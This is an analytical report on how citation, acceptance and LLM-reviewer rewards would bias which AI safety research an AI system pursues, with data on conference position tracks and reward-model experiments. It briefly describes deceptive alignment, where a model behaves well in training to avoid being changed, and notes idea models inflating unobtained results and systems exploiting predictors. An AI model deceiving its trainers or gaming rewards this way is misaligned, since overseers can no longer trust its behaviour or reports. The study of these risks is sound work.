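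The growth may be less than it looks. NeurIPS (2026) rejected 178 of the 969 for breaking its rule against AI-written papers and asked for proof that people had done the work on another 123. Without those 301, 668 remain, about as many as in 2025. Some of the 2025 papers were probably AI-written too, so the number written by people may still have risen.

Conceptual safety papers may be rare because reviewers often reject them. ICLR's record of rejected papers is the best place to test this. The analyst would label the type of evidence in every safety submission and compare acceptance rates for conceptual and measured work within each year. If 3% of about 1,500 safety submissions are conceptual, there are 45 a year, and an acceptance rate near 28% would have a standard error of almost seven points. One year's data would therefore show a difference only if reviewers accepted conceptual papers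 at half the usual rate or less. Three years of data would cut the standard error to about four points.

If reviewers of conceptual papers often ask for experiments and give low scores when there are none, that would be good evidence for this explanation. Counting how often reviewers of learning theory papers do the same would show whether the complaint is specific to safety.

There seems to be no study of why conceptual safety work is rare at these venues. But learning theory papers had a much higher acceptance rate than average at ICLR in 2024, and many of them depend mainly on proofs, so reviewers are evidently willing to accept work without benchmarks. A reviewer can check a proof line by line, but can't check a forecast of how future systems might deceive people in the same way. If reviewers do mark down conceptual safety work, the difficulty of checking it seems a likelier reason than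 a preference for experiments.

Conceptual and non-benchmark safety work may be rare at the venues because little of it exists. The number of accepted papers on agent foundations has barely grown since 2020. This could be either because hardly any new researchers have taken up the subject or because those who have are publishing elsewhere.

Most of the nearly 4,000 safety papers that Claude sorted are preprints, so they could help show whether the conferences are the reason conceptual work is rare there. If conceptual work were about 3% of that collection too, it would be hard to blame the conferences. But the collection leaves out most blog posts, where a lot of conceptual work appears, so a low share would be weaker evidence than a high one.

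The weakest explanation is that the work is too new. Agent foundations was already well represented among safety papers in 2020, so it is one of the older parts of the field. Control and model organisms are new and also rare, but they are mostly experimental. Publication is also fairly quick for accepted papers. Authors submitted papers to ICML 2026 in January and presented them in July.

The conferences have only recently made space for arguments. ICML opened its position track in 2024 and NeurIPS in 2025. Silva's data end in 2025, so they cover at most two years of these tracks, and a count for 2027 or 2028 could be quite different.

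### Position-paper tracks

ICML started its position paper track because many important contributions "do not fit the typical mold" of a conference paper. In the track's first year, ICML accepted 75 position papers and more than 2,600 main-track papers (ICML, 2024). The next year it accepted 73 position papers, listed by title in the computer science bibliography dblp (*42nd ICML 2025*, 2025).

ICML asks its 2026 reviewers of position papers to consider whether the position deserves more exposure, even if they disagree with it. The position must be "non-obvious, falsifiable and defendable against credible alternatives". The title must begin with "Position:" and state the claim, and the main text must answer at least one credible opposing view. Reviewers also judge the support for the claim, its importance, whether it will prompt constructive discussion, and whether the paper sets out who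 should do what next.

NeurIPS has similar rules. It allows authors to rely on reasoning, experiments or a synthesis of the literature, but claims about machine learning systems must rest on suitable technical research. Authors must explain in at most 250 words why their paper belongs in this track, and the chairs may reject a paper that clearly fits another track.

The position-paper tracks don't cover all conceptual work. Both conferences define a position paper as an argument about what should be done. A paper that defines a concept, proves a theorem or describes how a system might go wrong may not recommend anything, and would then have to go to the main track. Position papers can also include measurements. At ICML in 2026, one introduced a benchmark for whether AI tutors give in to students' mistakes, and another tested whether 14 age-estimation models could identify people. Treating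 all position papers as conceptual work, and no others, would therefore miss some conceptual papers and include some empirical ones.

In 2026, NeurIPS also began asking main-track authors to pick a contribution type. One type, "Concept & Feasibility", is for a highly novel idea too large to validate in a single paper (NeurIPS, 2026). The reviewing guidelines set a high bar for the originality and significance of these papers. Other types cover theory and negative results. If NeurIPS publishes acceptance rates by type, they would be the closest thing yet to a direct test of whether reviewers reject conceptual work.

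The only acceptance rate so far for position papers comes from NeurIPS 2025, whose position track accepted 40 of the 496 papers left after withdrawals and early rejections, or about 8% (NeurIPS, 2025). The main track accepted 24.5% (NeurIPS, *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*, 2025). At that rate, the position track would have accepted about 122 papers.

But the chairs had decided in advance to accept few papers so that each would get more attention, and they rejected some with high scores. The 8% acceptance rate therefore reflects the number of places more than the reviewers' opinion of arguments. The reviewing also went unusually badly. NeurIPS (2026) says that about 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive, and many researchers thought it was biased against technical topics. For 2026 the chairs planned to share reviewers with the other tracks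 and bring the acceptance rate closer to theirs.

Judging by title, seven of ICML's 73 position papers in 2025 were clearly about safety:

- one on humanity gradually losing its influence to AI systems;
- one on building safety methods that improve under stress;
- one on the data used to align models;
- one on the dangers of editing what a model knows;
- one on letting outsiders test models and report flaws;
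- two on how to understand what models do internally.

There is no good evidence that the position track favours safety. Safety papers were 6.4% of Silva's accepted papers that year, so between four and five would be expected among 73 papers, and seven or more would occur by chance about one time in five. A looser count could add six papers on neighbouring subjects, such as consumer protection, formal checks on AI agents and the future of work. That would raise the total from seven to 13, well above the expected number, but a definition loose enough to include those six would also find more safety papers in the main track.

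In any case, the tracks publish too few papers to change the overall picture. If NeurIPS's 40 papers included safety papers in the same proportion as ICML's, the two tracks together published about 11 safety papers in 2025, less than 1% of the 1,282 that Silva found.

Datasets may also differ in whether they include position papers. Silva's collection has 12,319 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS for 2025, 70 more than the other large count of those conferences. ICML had 73 position papers that year, so probably only one of the collections includes them. In 2024 the two totals differ by only one. Anyone combining such datasets can check by searching for titles that begin with "Position:".

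### Three conceptual papers and where they went

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, came out in 2019 as a preprint and a series of posts on the Alignment Forum, a site for safety researchers. It has no experiments. Hubinger and colleagues argue that training, which searches for a model that scores well, might find one that pursues a goal of its own, and that this goal might match the intended one only in situations that came up during training. A model that understood this could behave well in training just to avoid being changed, which they called deceptive alignment.

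The paper doesn't seem to have appeared at any conference, so a dataset of accepted papers wouldn't include it, however influential it was. An experiment on a related idea appeared at ICML in 2022. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to go to the end, which during training had earned the same reward as getting the coin.

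The experiment showed that a trained agent can keep its skills while pursuing the wrong goal. It didn't test the harder claim, that a capable model might hide such a goal. A reward based on acceptance would go to the 2022 paper but not the 2019 one.

In January 2025, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues posted the preprint *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any sudden takeover, because economies and governments serve people partly out of a need for their work and cooperation, and AI could remove that need. No experiment today could settle whether they are right, but ICML accepted the paper as a poster the same year. dblp lists it under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

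The new title fits ICML's rule that a title must state the claim, but it could make citations harder to count, because a database may keep the preprint and the conference version as separate records and split the citations between them. Anyone counting citations would have to match papers by author and abstract as well as by title.

The third paper is Ball and Hackemann's on censorship. Submissions to the track closed on 28 January 2026. By July the paper had been selected for a talk at ICML, according to the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML (2026)), and had won an award for position papers. It probably has few citations yet, so it would score very high under a reward based on talks and awards but near zero under one based on citations.

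All three papers are well known or prize-winning, so they can't show what happens to a typical conceptual paper. A better study would pick 50 conceptual posts at random from a single year and record which ones their authors later submitted to a conference, which ones were accepted, and how often other papers cited each version.

### The dispute over arguments without experiments

Some researchers think that reviewers undervalue arguments, and the evidence they cite is usually historical. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022), Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues read 100 highly cited ICML and NeurIPS papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19 and recorded what each presented as its merits. Performance, generalisation, efficiency and quantitative evidence were among the most common. Only 15% of the papers connected the project to a need in society, and 1% discussed possible harm.

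This shows what successful papers put forward, at least in the years before chatbots became widespread. It doesn't show that reviewers rejected other papers, because the sample has no rejected papers.

More recently, Diaz-Rodriguez argued in a position paper at ICML 2026 that machine learning has split into benchmark-driven engineering and idealised theory, and neglects the ideas in between. This argument supports only some conceptual safety work, because Diaz-Rodriguez wants authors to say what behaviour an idea predicts in modern models and then design an experiment that looks for it. The coin experiment would do very well under that rule, but an argument about systems that don't exist yet would still fail.

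On the other side, some think that the demand for evidence keeps out work that nobody can check. Even a weak experiment usually gives others something to check, such as a score they can try to reproduce, whereas a weak argument can be fluent and still leave a reviewer unsure what would count against it. The conferences seem to share this worry. For 2026, NeurIPS put more weight on how well authors argue their position and less on whether it will start a discussion. NeurIPS also warns in its call for papers that the urgency of a position doesn't excuse a lack of rigour, which safety researchers who write about catastrophe might heed.

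AI systems have made the worry more pressing because they make arguments easy to produce. NeurIPS ran its 2026 submissions through Pangram, a commercial program that splits a text into passages and estimates whether an AI wrote each one. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of the position papers and in 2.1% of a sample from the evaluations and datasets track. In 2025 the figures were 8.2% and 0.4%.

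Detectors make mistakes, but this one flagged no paper in full among 159 from an ethics conference in 2022, before ChatGPT. The chairs also ran it on shorter passages. They rejected 77 papers on a very high score alone, but wanted further evidence, such as an author's claim to have used no AI, before rejecting a lower-scoring paper outright. They object that AI text can depart from what its authors meant, and that submitting it leaves reviewers to check it. Their rule requires people to substantially write the final paper, so an AI system can help with the research behind a position paper but can't write it.

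The case for a filter is strong, but it only supports judging arguments strictly and doesn't justify preferring a benchmark to a good argument. Benchmark papers contain arguments too. An experiment can show that a training method makes a chatbot refuse more dangerous requests, but concluding that the method makes future systems safer also requires a view of what could go wrong.

Jha, Švarc and Bagiński make a similar point in another position paper at ICML in 2026. They distinguish three concepts of "AI alignment" and claim that work which helps under one can do harm under another. They want authors to separate the ideal they have in mind from the "alignment proxies" they measure, and to state the assumptions that connect the two. If they are right, researchers need conceptual work to find out whether their measurements matter. A field with very little of it could make steady progress on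 the wrong quantity, and reviewers may not notice the problem in a paper whose experiments are sound.

Neither side has shown how well reviewers judge arguments, though ICLR's records would allow a test. An analyst could collect accepted and rejected conceptual papers from several years ago that made definite claims about how models would behave. Judges who didn't know the decisions would then say which claims later experiments had supported. The results would show that reviewers had judged arguments well if the rejected papers held up much less often than the accepted ones, and poorly if both held up about equally often. The test would work only for claims that experiments have since tested, so it would leave out arguments about far more capable systems, where the disagreement is sharpest.

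## Building a reward from citations and review scores

An AI system's new idea has no citations or reviews yet, so a developer who wants to reward recognition needs a reward model to predict them. In one of the fullest examples, Tong and colleagues trained one model to judge which of two papers had more citations, then used it to train a second model to propose research ideas. Other groups have trained models to predict conference decisions or asked a language model to act as a reviewer.

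### Turning citation counts into matched pairs

Tong and colleagues define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can be expected to receive,

*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + …,

where *c*ₜ(*p*) is the number of new citations to paper *p* in year *t* after publication and E means the expected value. Nobody can observe that sum, so the training data use the count so far. Tong and colleagues admit that some important papers gather few citations at first, and such papers end up with the wrong label.

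They began with 2.1 million papers posted up to 2024 on arXiv, the preprint server that most machine learning researchers use. They paired papers from the same arXiv subcategory and a similar date, and marked the one with more citations as better. They kept a pair only if the gap was at least eight citations and at least 30% of the higher count. A pair with 40 and 28 citations passes, but a pair with 40 and 30 fails because the gap of ten is only 25% of 40. This left 720,341 pairs, with 83% in physics and only about 10% (75,530) in computer science.

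Under the eight-citation rule, a paper with fewer than eight citations can enter the data only as the loser of a pair, since no other paper can trail it by eight. If nearly all of a subject's papers are below that line, the subject appears in the training data almost entirely as losing papers.

arXiv has no subcategory for AI safety. Its computer science list includes machine learning, computation and language, artificial intelligence, cryptography and security, and computers and society, and the matching goes by each paper's primary subcategory. Safety papers are therefore compared with everything else filed in the same place. A paper on jailbreaks might face one on encryption or malware, and an interpretability paper could face almost anything in machine learning.

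Few training pairs can contain two safety papers. If 2% of the computer science papers were about safety, safety papers would fill about 3,000 of the 1.44 million places in the training pairs (a paper can fill more than one). If pairing ignored topic, only about 30 pairs would have safety papers on both sides. The real number would be somewhat higher because safety papers cluster in a few subcategories. The data can teach a model whether safety papers tend to be cited more than their neighbours, but they contain very little direct evidence about which safety papers are cited more than others. A model's predictions about that must come mostly from patterns it learned elsewhere.

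### Training the judge

The judge reads the titles, abstracts and dates of two papers, writes out its reasoning and answers A or B. Tong and colleagues trained it with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to the same question, in this case eight, and compares their rewards. A correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation.

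If six of the eight answers are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer gets a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73, so training strongly discourages the rare mistakes. If all eight are right or all are wrong, their rewards are the same and the model learns nothing from them. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point.

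Tong and colleagues trained judges from eight open language models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Their best judge started from a 30-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.

### How accurate the judge is

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so Tong and colleagues showed each test pair in both orders and counted it as correct only if the model was right both times. Random guessing would score 25% under this rule, and a model that always answered A would score zero. This bias is why one small untrained model scored only 5.3%.

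| Test | Pairs | 30B model before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers from the training period | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Review scores at ICLR | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Online attention (news, social media, policy documents) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

The citation tests for the training period use easier pairs than the training did. The papers in each test pair differ by at least 32 citations, and the less-cited paper has at most half as many as the other. The 82.7% accuracy is therefore for papers with clearly different citation counts, and it would presumably be lower for papers with similar counts.

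The review-score test is easier still. For each year, Tong and colleagues removed papers with unsure or divided reviewers, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest. The median gap within a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale, while accepted and rejected papers at ICLR 2026 differed by about 1.4 points on average. One published example pairs a paper on the logic of graph neural networks, rated 10, with one on a word list for judging sentiment in Amharic, rated 0. The 88.5% is good evidence that papers with high citation prospects and papers that reviewers love look alike at the extremes, but it is little evidence about the middle, where most decisions are hard.

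The trained judge also has only a narrow lead over general-purpose models. GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the main test without training on citations, 1.1 points behind the judge. On the computer science pairs, GPT-5.4 beat the judge by 87.5% to 83.5%, and MiniMax-M3 and GLM-5.1 also beat it. The reported percentages are consistent with a total of 248 computer science pairs, so GPT-5.4's lead there is about ten pairs and could be due to chance. Still, a developer working on AI research who already has a strong language model might gain little from the 720,341 pairs.

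A judge could also be right for an uninteresting reason. It never sees authors' names, but an abstract can give away a famous laboratory. When the judge compared Google's report on Gemini 2.5 with a university-style paper on extracting information from text, its written reasoning mentioned Gemini's "brand power". Tong and colleagues therefore built two harder tests:

- 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subcategories;
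- 245 pairs with closely related titles and abstracts, according to a model that measures how similar two texts are.

Training still improved both Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 points. Fame and broad topic therefore can't explain everything the judges learned, though Tong and colleagues say these controls don't remove every bias in citations.

Their examples give some idea of what else the judge uses. It picked a report on Kimi k1.5, a language model with high benchmark scores, over a machine-checked proof about temporal logic, and a software library for 3D data over a single method for 3D data. Its written reasoning favours tools that many people can reuse and topics that are currently popular. Tong and colleagues say that in the Kimi example the judge was right not to overvalue rigour in a niche subject. All of these examples are correct predictions, and the written reasoning may not be what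 produced the answers, so they illustrate the judge's taste without measuring it.

### Training a model to win a round robin

The second model receives a paper's title and abstract and writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. Tong and colleagues trained it using 4,000 papers from January to July 2025 as starting points, all of them already highly cited.

Nobody can say whether a single new idea deserves 0.6 or 0.7, but choosing between two ideas is easier. During training, the model proposes a group of ideas from the same starting paper, and the judge compares every idea with every other, as in a round-robin tournament. The reward for idea *i* in a group of *G* ideas is its win rate,

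*r*ᵢ = (1 / (*G* − 1)) × Σ *s*(*i*, *j*), summed over every other idea *j*,

where *s*(*i*, *j*) is 1 if the judge picks *i* over *j* and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose the model proposes four ideas, A to D, for following up a paper on lie detectors. Comparing every pair once takes six matches, with each idea in three.

| Idea | Beats | Loses to | Win rate | Push in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B, C, D | none | 3/3 = 1 | +1.34 |
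| B | C, D | A | 2/3 | +0.45 |
| C | D | A, B | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| D | none | A, B, C | 0 | −1.34 |

The last column shows each win rate after subtracting the average, 0.5, and dividing by the standard deviation, 0.37. If the judge had preferred D to B, the verdicts on B, C and D would have formed a cycle, and all three would have tied with a win rate of 1/3.

The average win rate in a group is always one half, because every match has exactly one winner. Four bad ideas therefore earn the same average reward as four excellent ones. The model learns which of its own ideas the judge ranks highest, but the reward doesn't indicate whether any of them is good.

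The actual groups had eight ideas each, so each group needed 28 comparisons. Tong and colleagues made these with their 4-billion-parameter judge, which scored 77.3% on the main test, rather than the 30-billion-parameter one. They also penalized drift from the starting model much less than when they trained the judges, so the idea model could change more to increase its reward.

### What the 81.5% win rate measures

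Tong and colleagues tested the 30-billion-parameter idea model against the same model before training by giving both 200 papers. Three language models (GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro) voted on each pair of ideas. The trained model won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% of the time on 200 papers published after the training period. A smaller idea model won 76.5% and 76.0% of the time, respectively.

Like the judge during training, the voters predicted which of the two would have more citations if both came out at the same time. So the figure shows that the model learned to write ideas that language models predict will be cited. Tong and colleagues checked that a majority of the three voters picks the more cited of two real papers 84.4% of the time, but real papers report finished research. Nobody carried out any of the proposed ideas, a limitation that Tong and colleagues acknowledge.

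Much of the improvement also didn't need citations. When Tong and colleagues trained the same idea model with an untrained 4-billion-parameter model as the judge, it still won 73.0% of the time on the first set of papers and 70.5% on the later one. Since no improvement would give 50%, the untrained judge produced about three quarters of the gain on the first set and about three fifths on the later one. Learning from citations appears to have added the remaining 8.5 and 12.5 points. With 200 papers, each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the 8.5-point difference is only about two standard errors from zero.

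Against stronger rivals, the trained model won 61.0% of comparisons with GPT-5.2, 58.5% with GLM-5 and 43.0% with Gemini 3 Pro. Its average win rate against the three rose from 30.3% before training to 54.2% after. These numbers are harder to interpret because the rivals were also the voters, and a language model may favor its own style of writing.

The proposed abstracts also claim results that nobody obtained. The prompt asks for an abstract like that of a typical academic paper, and such abstracts report findings. For one published idea, steering a model's exploration by its own uncertainty, the abstract claims that the method recovers correct answers the original model couldn't reach. Another, on financial reasoning, claims fewer errors than existing models. The judge compares these texts as if they described finished work, and the reward doesn't penalize claims that an experiment would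 refute. The idea model may therefore have learned, in part, to make bigger claims.

### Predicting conference decisions

A developer could train on acceptance instead. *PaperScorer* (Konan, Liu and Liu, 2026) trained models with 7 billion parameters to read an anonymised paper and answer "Accept" or "Reject". It used 24,888 ICLR submissions, half of them accepted, and 83,656 arXiv papers. In the arXiv set, a paper counted as rejected if it used a conference's template but never appeared in the proceedings, so some of the "rejected" papers may never have been submitted there.

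Models trained directly on the decisions did best when given images of the pages. They classified 68.3% of a balanced ICLR test set and 77.5% of a balanced arXiv test set correctly, where guessing would give 50%. The best general-purpose models scored 65.6% and 68.5%.

Conference decisions are partly luck, which limits how accurate any predictor can be. If a paper has a chance *p* of acceptance, two independent committees disagree about it with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). In an experiment at NeurIPS, the average *p* was about 0.26 and committees disagreed on about 23% of papers. Konan and colleagues fitted a distribution of *p* to those two figures and estimated that a perfect predictor would be right only 80.2% of the time on a balanced test. They call this a rough guide because it rests on one experiment.

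Their models were most accurate on papers that reviewers rated very high or very low, and near chance on those in between. The balanced test also makes the models look better than they are. At ICLR's real acceptance rate, "Reject" predictions were right 82% of the time, but "Accept" predictions only 47%. A system rewarded for each "Accept" would therefore get more than half of its rewards for papers that ICLR rejected, even before it learned to exploit the predictor.

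### Why reinforcement learning kept the bias

Konan and colleagues also tried GRPO, the algorithm that had worked for the citation judge. The model reasoned at length before deciding, and its reward was

*r* = 0.8 × (1 if the decision is right) + 0.2 × (1 if the answer has the required format).

Before training, the models predicted acceptance for more than 99% of the ICLR test papers. Afterwards, the version that read text still predicted acceptance for 93.2%, and the version that saw page images did so for 73.1%, although ICLR had accepted only half the papers. Accuracy was 56.1% for the text version and 55.0% for the image version. The text version identified only 13% of the rejected papers.

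Konan and colleagues suggest that a single noisy bit, accept or reject, is too little to guide a long chain of reasoning. The reward separates a good model from a trivial one only weakly. On a balanced set, a model that always answers "Accept" in the right format earns 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6 on average, while one as accurate as the best supervised model would earn only about 0.75. GRPO also learns only from differences in reward within a group of answers to the same prompt. If a model accepts 99.3% of the time and samples each answer independently, only about one in twenty groups of eight would contain a rejection.

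The citation judge could earn no more than half the reward by always giving the same answer, because it chose between two papers and the winner was equally likely to be in either position. Tong and colleagues also dropped pairs with small citation gaps, which removed many of the noisiest labels. Pairs of accepted and rejected papers from the same year and area might work better than single decisions for the same reasons, though Konan and colleagues didn't test that.

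### What the acceptance predictor responds to

Even a simple statistical model, given counts of a paper's features, correctly predicted 61.1% of the ICLR decisions. Length was the strongest sign of acceptance, and references to figures and appendices also counted in a paper's favour. Longer papers may well contain more work, but a system that writes papers for a reward like this could increase its reward by adding pages.

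Konan and colleagues suspect that the model also judges a paper by its overall look. When they shrank all the pages of each paper into one image, from which an untrained version of the model could read only about 30% of the text, accuracy fell by just 2.2 points. But they can't separate the effect of the paper's look from that of the words that stayed readable.

The predictor also becomes outdated quickly. Its accuracy dropped sharply from 2025 papers to 2026 papers, and models trained only on decisions up to 2025 did poorly on the later ones. A developer would have to keep retraining it, so the reward would change from year to year.

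Acceptance also predicts citations only weakly. Among ICLR 2025 papers, the model's estimated chance of acceptance and the human review scores both correlated with later citations at about 0.25, where 0 means the rankings are unrelated and 1 means they agree completely. The sample is small and covers a single year. If the figure holds, a system trained on acceptance would learn noticeably different things from one trained on citations.

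### Machine reviewers and their preferences by area

Developers can skip the training and ask a language model to review papers, but its decisions then depend heavily on the set-up. On the ICLR test set that Konan and colleagues used, GPT-5.5 accepted 73.6% of papers when it saw page images, 50.2% when it read text, and 10.0% when it ran as a coding agent that could open the files. It ranked papers about equally well in all three cases, so a machine reviewer's ranking is more dependable than its accept-or-reject decisions.

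Zhang and colleagues relied on order alone. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to act as an area chair who could accept only one of two papers, and repeated this 3 million times with random pairs from 7,158 ICLR 2024 submissions. That comes to about 840 comparisons per paper, at a cost of around $1,350. To turn the verdicts into a ranking, they used the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each paper a quality score *β* and assumes that

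P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*β*ᵢ − *β*ⱼ)).

If two papers have equal scores, each wins half the time, and a paper whose score is one point higher wins 73% of the time. Zhang and colleagues chose the scores that best fitted all the verdicts, then accepted as many papers from the top of the ranking as ICLR had.

The papers the model chose averaged 20.0 citations, compared with 19.4 for the papers people chose and 8.6 for a random selection. When the same model instead scored each paper individually, most scores were 6 or 7, and the selected papers averaged only 11.4 citations.

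Yet the machine accepted only 41% of the papers that people accepted. Both selections took 31% of all submissions, so chance alone would produce an overlap of 31%. Zhang and colleagues consider the result roughly on par with the 48% overlap between two human committees at NeurIPS in 2021. But those committees accepted about a quarter of papers, so chance would produce an overlap of only about 25%. Relative to chance, the human committees agreed with each other considerably more than the machine agreed with people.

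The differences by area were large.

| ICLR 2024 area | Accepted by people | Accepted by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 32% | 56% |
| Societal considerations | 30% | 51% |
| Optimisation | 31% | 12% |
| Learning theory | 50% | 12% |

Of about 535 submissions under societal considerations, the machine would have accepted roughly 270, while people accepted 160. The area isn't limited to safety, so the extra 110 papers don't show that the machine favors safety research.

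Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the preference, that language models learn from web text full of practical material and that they often struggle with difficult mathematics. The prompt may also have contributed, because it told the model to consider "practical implications" alongside novelty, significance, clarity and methodology. Running the same comparisons without those two words would show how much of the preference came from that instruction.

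When Zhang and colleagues forced the machine to accept the same number of papers in each area as people had, the average for the papers it selected fell only from 20.0 to 19.0 citations. Two selections can therefore have almost the same citation average even though one includes four times as much learning theory as the other, and a developer who checked only the average would miss the difference.

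The machine's favourites also resembled other submissions more closely than the human reviewers' favourites did, as measured by the similarity between each abstract and its closest neighbour at the same conference. Ten institutions supplied 37.2% of the machine's top-tier papers, compared with 26.7% for the human selection. Zhang and colleagues had not removed the influence of fame or fashion from the papers' text, and GPT-4o mini was not trained on ICLR's decisions. A developer who replaces human reviewers with a machine may therefore bring in preferences that no conference expressed.

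## Working out which alignment problems such a reward would favour

No published experiment seems to have trained a model to do research for recognition and then recorded which alignment problems it chose. The analysis below is therefore inferred from how the rewards work and from what researchers have measured in human-written papers.

Tong and colleagues came closest with the idea model they trained on predicted citations. But they sorted the judge's results only by broad field, such as computer science or physics, and didn't report whether training changed the subjects of the ideas. *Graphs of Research* (2026) describes an idea generator that learned from citation graphs. A language model again compared the ideas. In one published case, the generator's idea won 14 of 20 comparisons with one rival system and 13 of 20 with another, but lost 11 of 20 to a third, whose more elaborate proposal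 looked more polished. Polish can evidently win such comparisons, but a single case can't show whether an idea's subject also affects them.

The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Tong and colleagues trained an idea model on citations, and also a twin whose judge had no training on citation data. A developer could ask both models and their shared starting model for 1,000 alignment projects each, with no paper to follow up, and sort the ideas into the tracker's 17 subdomains. If agent foundations made up 4% of one model's ideas and 2% of another's, the gap would be about 2.6 standard errors. The twin is useful because training against any language model's judgments might change the choice of subject, so only the difference between the two trained models would come from citations.

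### What each reward passes on

A developer could reward acceptance, raw citation counts, or wins within matched pairs. They would teach a model different things.

| Reward | Between subdomains | Within a subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance | Favours high acceptance rates, perhaps in newer subdomains | Favours long papers with measured results |
| Raw citations | Favours older, crowded or fast-growing subdomains | Favours the kind of paper that occasionally gets hundreds of citations |
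| Matched pairs | Favours subdomains that usually beat the papers they were matched with | Favours the kind of paper that wins most often |

An acceptance reward directly favours subdomains with high acceptance rates, regardless of how many papers they have accepted. Xu and colleagues compared the 20 ICLR topics with the highest acceptance rates to the 20 with the lowest. Reviewers gave the low group lower scores, 4.49 on average against 5.11. Area chairs also accepted a smaller share of its papers at every score level, by 7 percentage points at a score near 4.0 and 21 points near 5.5. Some gap was inevitable because Xu and colleagues chose the groups by acceptance rate. Even so, a reward model trained on decisions would learn both the reviewers' and the area chairs' preferences.

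Without acceptance rates for each subdomain of safety research, it isn't clear which ones this reward would favour. Reviewers seem to like new topics, which might help work on monitoring or deceptive models, but that advantage can fade quickly. Papers on test-time scaling (letting a model compute for longer before it answers) rose from 34 in 2025 to 323 in 2026, while their acceptance rate fell from 55.9% to 37.5%. A reward model trained on the 2025 decisions would have scored such papers too highly in 2026.

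Xu and colleagues chose their ten new topics, including test-time scaling, partly because those topics later grew, so their comparison can't show how reviewers treat a new subject that stays small. AI control, with nine papers in the tracker's eight years, would not have qualified.

An AI system that writes papers with little effort could also send a conference a great many on whichever subject was rewarded most. Past data give little reason to expect that this would quickly make the subject less rewarding. Across ICLR's areas, growth in submissions between 2024 and 2026 had almost no correlation with the change in acceptance rate (−0.05). Submissions on datasets and benchmarks grew by 459%, while their acceptance rate fell by only 3.6 percentage points.

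Raw citation counts would tend to favour older subjects. If a developer trained a reward model on papers from 2019 to 2025 without adjusting for date, the subjects of 2019 would look valuable because papers on them had six more years to collect citations. Crowded subdomains would gain too. Judging by the non-benchmark papers that Chu and colleagues collected, a system rewarded per citation would get about 2.5 times as much reward from jailbreaks as from prompt injection, even if prompt injection were the more dangerous problem.

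In the same collection, two citation rewards could favour different kinds of paper. Non-benchmark papers had more citations on average, so a reward based on raw counts would favour them. But benchmark papers won slightly more of the pairings, perhaps by chance, so a pairwise reward would lean towards benchmarks if it learned any preference at all.

Matching removes differences only between the groups the developer matched on. Tong and colleagues matched on arXiv subcategory and date, but interpretability and agent foundations papers can share a subcategory. If one kind usually gets more citations, the judge can learn to prefer it.

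If a developer instead paired papers only within the same subdomain, every subdomain would win exactly half its comparisons, so the data would contain no preference between subdomains. The judge would still give an answer if asked to compare ideas from two subdomains, but that answer would depend on tendencies that nobody had chosen or checked.

Much of the judge's taste in safety research would probably come from other fields, because the training data contain so few pairs of safety papers. When Tong and colleagues trained their 30-billion-parameter judge on computer science alone, its accuracy on physics pairs rose from 64.4% to 70.9%, so part of what a judge learns carries over to fields it hasn't trained on. Its accuracy reached 81.2% when the training data included physics pairs.

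One published example hints at that general taste. The judge correctly picked a new training algorithm over a method for generating training data, reasoning that optimisation algorithms last longer than data pipelines, which change often. In alignment, the same taste would favour a new way to train on human preferences over a careful study of what those preferences are.

### A worked example with invented win rates

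Suppose an AI system chooses which subdomain to work in, and at first chooses in the same proportions as human researchers. The tracker found 657 interpretability papers and 27 on agent foundations, so the system proposes about 24 interpretability projects for each one on agent foundations. A judge then compares its ideas with ideas on all kinds of subjects. Suppose interpretability ideas win 55% of the time and agent foundations ideas win 40%. Both win rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

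At every training step, the system multiplies each subdomain's weight by exp(win rate). After *n* steps the ratio between the weights is

(657 / 27) × exp(*n* × (0.55 − 0.40)).

The table compares this with two other cases. In one, both subdomains win equally often. In the other, the win rates are 55% and 40% but the system starts with equal weights.

| Steps | Win rates of 55% and 40% | Equal win rates | 55% and 40%, equal start |
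|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| 5 | 51 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 2.1 to 1 |
| 10 | 109 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 20 | about 490 to 1 | 24 to 1 | 20 to 1 |

After 20 steps, the data account for a factor of 24 and the reward for a factor of 20. With equal win rates, the system still gives agent foundations only 4% of its projects, but that share doesn't come from the reward. Someone who audits a trained system therefore needs a record of what it proposed before training, or they might attribute a ratio of 24 to 1 to the reward.

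The starting ratio isn't perfectly separate from reviewers' preference, because the tracker counts accepted papers. If reviewers had been rejecting agent foundations papers for years, the 24 to 1 would already reflect that preference. A language model has also read preprints and forum posts, so its starting ratio could be quite different. The choice of dataset matters a little too. Silva found 761 interpretability papers and 37 on agent foundations, which gives 21 to 1 at the start and about 410 to 1 after 20 steps.

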